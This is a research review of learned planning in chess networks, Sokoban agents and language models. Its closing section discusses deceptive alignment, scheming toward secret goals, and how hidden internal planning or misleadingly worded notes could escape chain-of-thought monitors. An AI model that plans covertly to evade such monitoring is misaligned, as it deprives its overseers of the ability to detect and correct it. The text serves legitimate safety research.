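| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 8,648 | 23,601 |
| Loss at layer 13 | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Loss at the output | 2.22 | 0.52 |

The last layer makes the match worse in the forgotten puzzles and better in the solved ones by almost the same amount. Because there are more solved puzzles, the average loss over both sets falls from about 1.21 to 0.98. So the last layer helps more than it hurts even in a collection full of sacrifices, though these two sets exclude puzzles that T82 doesn't solve at any layer.

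Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the forgotten puzzles are failures of the network and not of its training objective. That is right for each position taken separately, but training minimizes the average loss over the positions that occur in self-play, and these puzzles probably never occurred there. A habit that lowers the loss in millions of ordinary positions can persist even if it gives the wrong answer in a few unusual ones that are missing from the training data.

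### How much search recovers the sacrifice

The full Leela program usually corrects the mistake. The researchers ran it on the forgotten puzzles with searches of different sizes, first with T82's normal policy and then with the policy from layer 13, keeping the value output the same. The table shows the percentage of puzzles in which the program played the correct first move.

| Nodes searched | Normal policy | Layer-13 policy |
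|---|---|---|
| 1 (raw policy) | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| 8 | 53.7 | 75.3 |
| 32 | 78.3 | 86.4 |
| 128 | 92.0 | 94.8 |
| 800 | 97.8 | 98.6 |
| 2,048 | 99.1 | 99.3 |

Search can find these sacrifices because the normal policy still gives them a median probability of 15.9 percent, and the value output is usually high for the resulting position. In most of the 49 puzzles where the training search failed to favor the solution, the cause was a wrong value estimate.

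Search needs more nodes to correct the error because the last layer favors safer moves. With the layer-13 policy, 8 nodes recover almost as many forgotten puzzles as 32 nodes do with the normal policy. The comparison somewhat favors layer 13, because the researchers selected puzzles that the normal policy fails.

Including the solved puzzles makes the comparison fairer. Across the two sets combined, the normal policy finds the first move in about 73 percent of puzzles without search, and the layer-13 policy in about 68 percent. With 8 nodes of search, the normal policy finds it in about 88 percent and the layer-13 policy in about 92 percent. A raw policy has to choose a move immediately, so it benefits from discounting a sacrifice that may not work. A search can try the sacrifice and drop it if it fails, so in positions like these it does better with a policy that discounts such sacrifices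 less.

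## Planning learned by Sokoban agents that never used search

Leela's policy network trains on the results of a tree search, so it could have learned any look-ahead by imitating that search. Researchers have studied agents (programs that act in an environment) that learn to play the puzzle game Sokoban only from reward, to find out whether a network can learn to plan without a search to imitate.

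### Why a hasty push can lose the puzzle

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. Like Go ladders, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete when the grid can be any size.

The small level below follows a pattern from the experiments in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025). P is the player, A and B are boxes, a and b are targets, and # is a wall.

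```
#########
#...#####
#.PAa.Bb#
#...#####
#...#####
#########
```

Box A is next to target a. If the player pushes it there immediately, it blocks the only entrance to the corridor, and the player can never get behind box B. The player instead has to walk around box A and push it down, away from the target. The player can then enter the corridor, push B onto b, come back out, and push A up and then right onto a. This solution takes 17 moves.

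Agents usually earn 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, lose 1 for pushing it off, and earn 10 for finishing the level. In the version used here, they also lose 0.1 points per step, and a level ends after 120 steps. The 17-move solution therefore earns 2 + 10 − 1.7 = 10.3 points. Pushing box A onto its target at once earns 0.9 points on the first move, but the level then runs to the step limit and the final score is 1 − 12 = −11.

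This poses the same problem as a sacrifice in chess, because the move with the best immediate reward is wrong and the correct push earns no reward until later. Unlike a chess sacrifice, it doesn't require the player to give up anything it already has.

### Learning from reward alone

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents on 900,000 Sokoban levels, each with four boxes and a playable area of 8 × 8 squares. After an agent takes an action a, training changes the weights in proportion to

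(G − v) × ∇ log p(a).

G is the total reward that follows, with later rewards counting slightly less, v is the reward the network had predicted, and p(a) is the probability it gave the action. The symbol ∇ is the direction of change in the weights that raises log p(a) fastest. Training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than predicted and less likely if it turns out worse. AlphaZero's network learns from a search's preferences among all the moves in a position, but this agent gets only a number for the action it tried. Its training uses no search and gives the network no model of the rules.

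The best network was a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next. Each of its three layers has 32 memory channels, and each channel is a grid laid out like the board, with one number for every square. The network runs all three layers three times before each action, giving nine rounds of computation.

The DRC solved 99 percent of new levels. A large network without memory solved 96 percent, and three networks with built-in planning procedures solved between 56 and 84 percent. Guez and colleagues also collected hard levels that an earlier DRC had failed to solve in ten attempts. A deeper DRC solved 80 percent of these in less than 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94 percent, including some that the deeper DRC missed, but took 10 hours.

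Guez and colleagues made trained agents wait for up to ten steps before their first move. The board stayed the same while the network kept computing, and the agents solved about 5 percent more of the medium-difficulty levels. An agent that just recalls a stored response would gain little from the extra time. However, the result doesn't show what the network computes while it waits.

### Pacing while a plan forms

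Trained DRC agents sometimes walk in a circle and return to the same square without touching a box, even though each step lowers their score. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and found that most of this pacing gives the network time to improve its plan.

Researchers recorded 13,702 cases of a Sokoban agent walking in a cycle in medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five steps. When they made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early cycles disappeared. When they instead replaced individual cycles with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 more steps in at least 60 percent of levels. The cycles therefore mattered mostly for the extra computation they gave the agent.

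The rewards explain why training would favor this habit. In the small level, the agent gets 21.3 more points for solving the puzzle than for failing. Five steps of pacing lose it 0.5 points, but a 2.4-percentage-point increase in the chance of success would make up for that, ignoring the discount on later rewards.

Waiting for six steps raised the agent's success rate by 4.7 percent. In the levels it solved only with this extra time, the agent otherwise pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which is the kind of mistake that loses the small level. The success rate fell slightly beyond 16 waiting steps.

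### Reading the planned pushes

Bush and colleagues looked for the plan itself in a DRC's memory. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction the next such push would go. Other probes predicted how the agent would next step onto each square. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square.

Most squares never have a box pushed off them, so a probe that always predicted "never" would be right most of the time. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and drops if a probe misses pushes or predicts pushes that don't happen. In the middle layer, the box probes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. Probes given the square's contents instead of the network's memory scored at most 0.31, or at most 0.42 when also given the eight neighboring squares.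 The network must therefore have computed most of what the probes read.

The agents also plan far ahead. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues used a similar probe to predict over 90 percent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. By comparison, the clearest chess results concern the third ply. But a Sokoban agent has no opponent to interfere with its plans, so its moves are much easier to predict.

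Bush and colleagues read the probes repeatedly before and between moves, which let them follow a plan as it formed. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and several often grew at once. In some levels, the network first planned a route through a corridor that the box couldn't pass, then replaced it with a longer route that worked. In others, it planned to push two boxes to the same target and later redirected one of them.

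The researchers also changed some levels during play. When they put a wall across a planned route, the network found another route. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network switched to it in some levels but not others. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for better ones. All these cases come from levels that the researchers designed to make the plans easy to follow, so they don't show how often the network revises a plan correctly.

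A more systematic test used levels like the small one above, with corridors of four lengths. With a corridor of 2 squares, the agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting. To reach that rate, it needed two waiting steps with a corridor of 10 squares and three with one of 14. In the examples with the longest corridor, the planned path grew backwards from the far end. Once the path reached the entrance, the network changed its plan and pushed the nearby box out of the way. Together, the longer waits and the growing path are good evidence that the network works out the route step by step, though the waits alone might only reflect the time a warning signal needs to cross the board.

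### Writing a different plan into the network

Bush and colleagues tested whether the network uses these plans by changing them and checking whether the agent's behavior changed. Each probe output, such as "right" or "never", corresponds to a direction in the 32 numbers that the memory holds for a square. Adding that direction to the square's numbers makes the network represent that output.

Researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They then edited the agent's activations, adding a vector for "never" at the squares of the short route and a vector for a direction of movement at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route, as a percentage. The control rows use random vectors of similar size.

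| Change to the plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own path | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Random control | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Route of a box | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Random control | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The researchers used 200 levels for each kind of change, but these were only 25 designs with their rotations and reflections. The controls also varied widely. Still, the gap is large, especially in the third layer, and a trial counted as a success only if the agent completed the whole level by the long route.

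Another experiment, more relevant to delayed payoff, used 200 corridor levels that the agent always failed unless it had time to wait. The researchers edited the agent's memory only at the target at the entrance, to indicate that the agent would step onto that square on its way into the corridor. In the small level, this would be like inserting the fourth move of the solution before the agent had made the first. The edit often led the agent to push the nearby box out of the way and solve the level, most reliably when the researchers made it in the second layer.

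Inserting a later move caused the Sokoban agent to choose an earlier move that prepared for it. This is stronger evidence of planning than any published chess experiment provides. Jenner and colleagues had not managed a comparable test in chess.

The plans also appeared during training at about the same time as the benefit from waiting. Bush and colleagues tested the network after every million steps for the first 50 million. Versions whose plans the probes decoded more accurately also solved more additional levels when given five steps to wait. This fits the idea that waiting helps by improving the plan, but the timing alone is weak evidence because many abilities improve early in training.

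### How the network extends and abandons a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the planning procedure to individual weights. They examined all 96 channels of the DRC's memory by hand and found that 59, which they call path channels, store future movements. A high value at a square in a "push right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times.

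When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the agent's success rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3 percent. The agent therefore relies heavily on remembering its plan. Editing the movement channels also changed the agent's next action in 88.1 percent of cases.

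The network extends a route with kernels, small grids of weights that compute each square's new value from the squares around it. A simplified version for pushes to the right along one row is

new r(x) = S(f × r(x − 1) + b × r(x + 1) + m(x)).

Here r(x) is the strength of the plan to push a box right from square x, and S keeps the result within limits. The weight f extends the route forwards and b extends it backwards. m(x) comes from the board and is positive beside a box or target, where a route can start, and negative at an obstacle.

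For example, if a box is on square 1 and its target is on square 7, with nothing between them, the plan needs a rightward push from each of squares 1 to 6. The board supplies the marks on squares 1 and 6. One round of computation adds squares 2 and 5, and the next adds 3 and 4, which completes the route. Working forwards from the box alone would take five rounds.

The same weights can remove a route that doesn't work. A wall on square 4 gives that square a negative value, which the backward weight passes to square 3, then to square 2. The plan to go right weakens until another direction at the box becomes stronger. Other kernels turn a route in a new direction, but their weights are smaller, so a route tends to continue straight until something blocks it. Competing directions on the same square also suppress each other, which usually leaves only one.

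The researchers tested the role of the negative values by making them positive. In one large level, this made the network plan a route through a wall. They repeated the test in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was about to disappear next to a negative value. Changing the sign preserved that part of the plan in 85.1 percent of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9 percent for the short-term ones. Short-term channels also use negative values to choose between directions, which may explain the lower figure.

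Four other DRC networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar channels and kernels, so the procedure is not an accident of one training run, although all five networks have the same design.

### Whether this is search

Bush and colleagues describe the procedure as a search that runs in both directions and extends several routes in parallel. Taufeeque and colleagues were more doubtful in their 2024 study. They found no sign that the network assigned a value to each complete plan and then picked the highest. The number of waiting steps it needed for a level was also only weakly related to how many positions a standard search algorithm had to examine. They had low confidence in this conclusion.

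In a later experiment on how the network chooses between routes, Taufeeque and colleagues took a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They wrote both into the network's memory, each without its last two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one because that route's signal arrived more strongly. When the longer route was missing three squares, the network chose the shorter one. It normally chooses short routes because they connect sooner, and it does not seem to compare their lengths.

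The Sokoban network's planning is a limited form of learned search by the definition used for chess. The network represents several routes, drops those that fail and keeps one that works. But it selects a route through a kind of race between signals, whereas AlphaZero's search compares estimates of the final result. This method works well when almost any complete route will do, but it would be a poor way to judge a chess sacrifice because a line that reaches its goal quickly may still lose to a better defense.

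### How far the result carries over to chess

Several features of Sokoban make this kind of planning easier to learn. The rules never change, and each push affects only neighboring squares, which suits a network whose memory has the same layout as the board. The targets are also visible from the start, so the network can work backwards from them, whereas in chess the position that justifies a sacrifice isn't marked on the board.

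Sokoban also has no opponent, so a plan can be a single sequence of moves that stays valid if the agent carries it out correctly. A chess player has to prepare for every good reply, and the evidence for look-ahead in Leela's network was weakest for the opponent's moves. The Sokoban studies can't strengthen that evidence. Bush and colleagues also report early evidence of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in any environment.

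The learned procedure has a limited range even in Sokoban. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the DRC to larger grids by replacing its output stage with probes. The adapted network solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 × 15 squares but failed at 16 × 16 no matter how long it waited. The 2025 study traced such failures to signals that faded as a route got longer. The network could solve zigzags up to 25 × 25 after the weights that maintain and extend the plan were multiplied by 1.2.

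The network had therefore learned a rule that works beyond its training levels, but its weights were only strong enough for small grids. More time to compute doesn't help if the plan fades before it is complete. The graph-searching networks described earlier had a similar limit.

The most important difference from Leela's raw policy is that a DRC can keep working on the same plan. Five waiting steps add 45 rounds of computation, and its memory carries the unfinished plan into the next move. Leela's T82 network has 15 layers and starts from scratch for every position. The DRC's success therefore doesn't show that a single pass can plan equally well.

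Taufeeque and colleagues addressed that question more directly in 2024 with a ResNet, a convolutional network with no memory, which also learned from reward alone. A probe predicted the network's future box moves with an F1 score of 0.845, and it predicted about 80 percent of them 50 steps ahead. Probes on separate layers showed that the plan improved through the early layers of a single pass.

The ResNet solved 97.9 percent of ordinary levels, compared with 99.3 percent for the DRC. On medium-difficulty levels, the ResNet solved 59.4 percent and the DRC solved 76.6 percent, even though the ResNet had more than twice as many weights. The networks differ in ways besides memory, so memory may not explain the whole gap. The probe results are weaker evidence than changing a plan and observing what the agent does, but they suggest that a single pass can produce a long plan in a game like Sokoban.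 Waiting or pacing does not help the ResNet, because it would repeat the same computation on the same board. It has to act on whatever plan that one pass produces.

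## What the game results imply for language models that act without a written plan

A language model, like Leela's policy network, has a fixed number of layers, and it produces each token in one pass through them. Unlike Leela, it can write out its reasoning before it answers. A person or another program can monitor this written reasoning, called a chain of thought, for signs of a harmful plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) warn in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model that plans internally might be able to scheme (work towards a secret goal) without alerting the monitor.

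### The inference from stored foresight

The chess results seem to support this concern. A raw policy outputs only a move, yet it sometimes gives up material for a later gain. If a language model could do the same outside games, it might accept a loss now for a gain much later, and we could not conclude from a lack of written reasoning that it had no plan.

A language model could act for a delayed payoff without a written plan in two ways. Training could store the results of planning as a habit, or the model could work out future steps while it chooses the present one. A habit can reflect only payoffs that occurred during training, such as the game results that AlphaZero's value network learned from. Training provides no such results for a plan to earn people's trust for a year and then abuse it, so a model would have to compute that plan or generalise from something that was rewarded in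 training.

The concern goes back at least to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Useful behavior alone does not make a system an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything.

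Training searches for good weights, so it is an optimizer. If the resulting network is also an optimizer, its objective may differ from the one its developers used. For example, an agent trained to reach doors that were all red might go to other red objects when the doors are blue. The case most like a sacrifice is what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a network with a different objective does what training rewards because doing so helps it pursue that objective later.

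They use a simple model to explain when training would favor a network that searches. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, and each needs a different policy. Training has a total amount of optimization P, measured in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining options. It costs f(x) to build a network that can do x bits of searching for itself. The total optimization available in each situation is then

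(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Training must divide the effort left after building the network's search ability among all N kinds of situation, but the network can apply its own search entirely to the one it faces. Suppose training has 10,000 units of effort, and producing a network that does x units of search uses 10x² of them. The total effort applied to each situation is then (10,000 − 10x²)/N + x, which is highest at x = 1 for 20 kinds of situation and at x = 10 for 200. More varied tasks therefore favor networks that do more of the searching themselves.

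Hubinger and colleagues thought that a plain network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. Plain networks now play chess well, but experiments on T82 have not shown that the network compares lines of play as a tree search does, so the prediction is at best partly confirmed.

### Jenner's reservations

Jenner finds the discovery of look-ahead in T82 scientifically interesting but only mildly useful for AI safety. The usual safety concern is a general search that could pursue whatever goal it contains. Any search in Leela would be specific to chess and probably rely on many chess heuristics. Jenner thinks it quite unlikely that the network has a compact representation of its objective that someone could replace with another, although the study did not look for one.

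Jenner also doubts that a vague understanding of how a network plans would help much with safety, and knows of no compelling use for it. The team found evidence of look-ahead without learning much about how it works. Researchers who want to find a part of a network that matters for safety might do better to look for it directly, for instance with a probe.

The point about general search is a good reason not to treat T82 as a small version of a scheming language model. A network whose look-ahead works in only one domain could not easily apply it to a new goal, and the ability to do so is what makes a secret plan so concerning. Monitoring is still a problem, because such a network can delay a payoff within its domain without leaving a written trace.

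### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyming verse gives some of the most direct evidence that a language model can prepare for a later word. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line ending in "grab it", and the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

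When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model chose earlier words that led up to "habit" instead. Of the positions they tested, the line break was the only one where changing the planned word affected the ending. They also inserted features for "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70 percent of cases. After a first line about books that ended in "delight", inserting "green" made the model write a sensible line about shelves that led up to "vibrant and green", even though this broke the rhyme.

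As in the Sokoban experiments, inserting a later step changed the earlier steps that prepared for it. But the plan covers only one line. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they studied, and their method may have missed some in the rest.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for similar planning in Qwen-3, a family of models with public weights. They require evidence of both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to that word.

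Their simplest test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose correctly between "a" and "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". The model with 14 billion weights chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it. Removing the features for the planned word lowered the probability of "an", and multiplying those features by five in cases the models had got wrong raised it.

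The same models did much less planning in couplets. The 14-billion-weight model normally found a full rhyme about 60 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, it matched the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But the words it then wrote before the rhyme did not make the new rhyme more likely. With the new rhyme features still in place, the model was just as likely to reach that rhyme from the words it had originally written.

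Studies of other models disagree about how common such planning is. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, but patching indicated that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information. By contrast, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights.

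Different methods may explain part of this disagreement. *What's the plan?* used steering, which shows that a model can respond to an added signal. Patching is better evidence of what information a model uses on its own.

### Preparation and useful leftovers

A probe may predict later tokens even if the model has not prepared for them. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, compare two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help with the next token but will help with a later one. In "breadcrumbs", the information that helps most with the next token also happens to be useful later.

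Ordinary training encourages pre-caching because an error at a later token also changes how the model processes earlier ones. In a method they call myopic training, Wu and colleagues removed this part of the training signal. If the resulting model does much worse than a normally trained one, pre-caching must have been important.

The first experiment used an artificial task in which the answer sometimes depended on the sines of the ten previous numbers. A small network can solve this task much more easily if it computes each sine as the number arrives and stores the result. The normally trained networks had errors between 0.003 and 0.096, while the myopic ones had errors between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering zero gave an error of 1.26. Transformers can therefore learn to prepare for later tokens when a task strongly rewards it.

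On ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. The researchers trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, with 124 million weights. The normal version had a loss of 3.28, the myopic version 3.40, and a version that could not use earlier tokens 5.33. The myopic model thus kept about 94 percent of the benefit of earlier text, since (5.33 − 3.40) / (5.33 − 3.28) ≈ 0.94. Preparation mattered more in larger models, but the largest one tested had only 2.8 billion weights.

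*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports the breadcrumbs explanation. In Google's Gemma 2, features that looked like pre-caching contributed less to predictions of later tokens than features that directly helped predict the next token. The test covered predictions up to five tokens ahead.

These results describe ordinary text, where most words need little preparation, so averages could easily hide planning in the few places that need it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task. In text generated from a formal grammar, a model's internal values mostly carried information about the next few tokens, but in path-finding tasks they carried information about tokens much further ahead.

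### How far models can plan without writing

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many steps models can plan without writing them down. They used graphs in which several branches of equal length lead away from a starting point. The model receives the links and the end of one branch as its goal, and has to name the first point after the start on the way there. A graph's depth is the number of links in each branch. At depth two, the answer is the point next to the goal, so the test begins at depth three.

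The branches look alike near the start, so a model can do better than guessing only by tracing the connection between the start and the goal. Each model that the researchers trained was given problems of only one depth at a time and learned only from the correct answer.

| Model | Greatest depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million weights, trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, after training on the task | 3 |
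| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o, after training on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, no examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, a few examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Models trained to write out the steps | 20 |

The figures without written steps are generous, because Xu and colleagues counted a depth if the model did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches, even if it still made many mistakes. With written steps, they tested depths only up to twenty, so the true limit there may be higher. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and its score may not apply to stronger models released later that year. Steps in a graph can't be converted into minutes of human work, so these results don't show how long a practical task a model could complete without writing.

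The main difficulty seems to be discovering the method during training. Models trained directly on graphs of depth six, seven or eight never did better than guessing, but models trained on shallower graphs could sometimes solve graphs up to depth eight. At the greater depths, a model got no credit until it could do the whole calculation, so it had no easier successes to learn from.

Chess training is easier to learn from because every game that ends in checkmate contains positions at different distances from mate, so a network can learn the closest ones first. The graph-searching networks of Saparov and colleagues, described earlier, also trained on a mixture of distances, and they looked much further ahead than the small transformer here. A language model whose training includes easier versions of a problem might therefore exceed the limits in the table.

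Learning to write out the steps can also help a model do without them later. Xu and colleagues taught their small transformer to write the route, then gradually removed the written steps from its training. It solved graphs of depth six perfectly when they had two branches, compared with a limit of depth three when it learned from answers alone. This method, which resembles amortised planning, worked less well on graphs with more branches.

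A model's design also limits how much it can calculate between written tokens. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define a measure of this limit, the longest chain of computation between human-readable outputs. They calculated an upper bound of 11,662 operations for Gemma 3 27B.

The bound of 11,662 sequential operations allows far fewer than 11,662 planning steps, because one step may need hundreds of operations. Adding two numbers counts as one operation, and adding 1,000 numbers takes about ten, since many of the additions can happen at the same time. Training also might not find a method that uses all the available depth.

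### How language models differ from chess networks

Foresight is unusually easy to learn in chess because the rules never change, the whole position is visible, and each game ends with an exact result. Leela's networks also train toward a single goal on vast numbers of games. A language model that helps run a business works with incomplete information, and its training may never include how a decision turned out.

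Training a model to predict text also encourages planning less than self-play does. Hanna and Ameisen point out that during text-prediction training, the model always continues from the real text. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it still receives the correct "an" at the next step. A chess program that makes a bad move in self-play has to continue from the resulting position.

This difference shrinks when developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, letting it attempt whole tasks and rewarding good results. The model then has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier outputs, which Hanna and Ameisen suggest may put more pressure on it to plan. The Sokoban agents learned to plan from reward alone, so a language model may also learn to plan without a search to imitate.

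The greater variety of tasks makes foresight learned from repeated experience less reliable, because a model can't store a suitable habit for every situation. But Hubinger and colleagues argue that variety makes it more useful for a model to search for a solution itself.

The most important difference between game-playing networks and language models is probably that a language model can write down an intermediate result and continue from it. In the graph experiment, models learned the 20-step task in only 20 training updates when they could write out the steps. If training allows written reasoning, models will probably learn to use it for long calculations before they learn to do them internally.

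This protects monitoring only for tasks that a model can't do without writing. If a model writes down reasoning that it could do internally, further training could stop it from doing so, for example by penalizing long answers or suspicious statements. Such training would not necessarily produce hidden search. Hubinger and colleagues expect limits on computing time to favor stored heuristics, which might work badly in new situations.

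A model scheming against people would also have to anticipate their responses. T82 gives little reason to expect this ability, since the evidence for look-ahead was weakest for the opponent's moves. T82 also sometimes works out a winning sacrifice and then plays a different move. So a monitor that found signs of a plan inside a language model would still need evidence that the model would act on it.

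### Patience across many actions

The rhyme experiments concern planning within one output. To delay a payoff across hundreds of actions, a model has to choose the later payoff over an immediate one each time it acts. It could do this if it had a stable aim or retained its plan.

A language model with a stable aim might not need to remember its plan. A chess player without memory can continue a plan if each new position leads to the next step, and an AI agent's files and messages could record its progress as the board does in chess. An agent that always gave the same weight to a distant payoff could pass up many smaller gains without writing down why. But its aim would have to stay the same across very different situations, and evidence that a network looks a few plies ahead in chess has little bearing on whether an agent's aim would be that stable.

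An agent could instead record its plan in ordinary written notes, which a monitor can read, though the agent might word them misleadingly. A transformer can also use the internal values it computed for earlier tokens, which is how a planned rhyme can affect the rest of a line. These values don't remove the limit on serial computation, because information from a late layer can return to an early one only through a written token.

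Other designs would make hidden planning easier. Hubinger and colleagues note that a network that can save intermediate results has more time to finish a complex search, as the Sokoban agents did when they waited. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that in a recurrent language model, the longest hidden chain of computation grows with the text. With 60 layers and 100,000 tokens, information could pass through about 100,060 stages without appearing as readable text, compared with 60 in a transformer. A model with a lasting memory that people could not read would have no fixed limit, because the memory could hold the results of any amount of earlier computation.

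Researchers could test for patience by giving an agent pairs of long tasks that differ only in whether waiting leads to a larger reward later. An agent that waits only when it does must be using information about the later reward. Researchers could then delete the agent's notes partway through a task to help show whether it depends on a remembered plan or can work out again from the current situation that it should wait.
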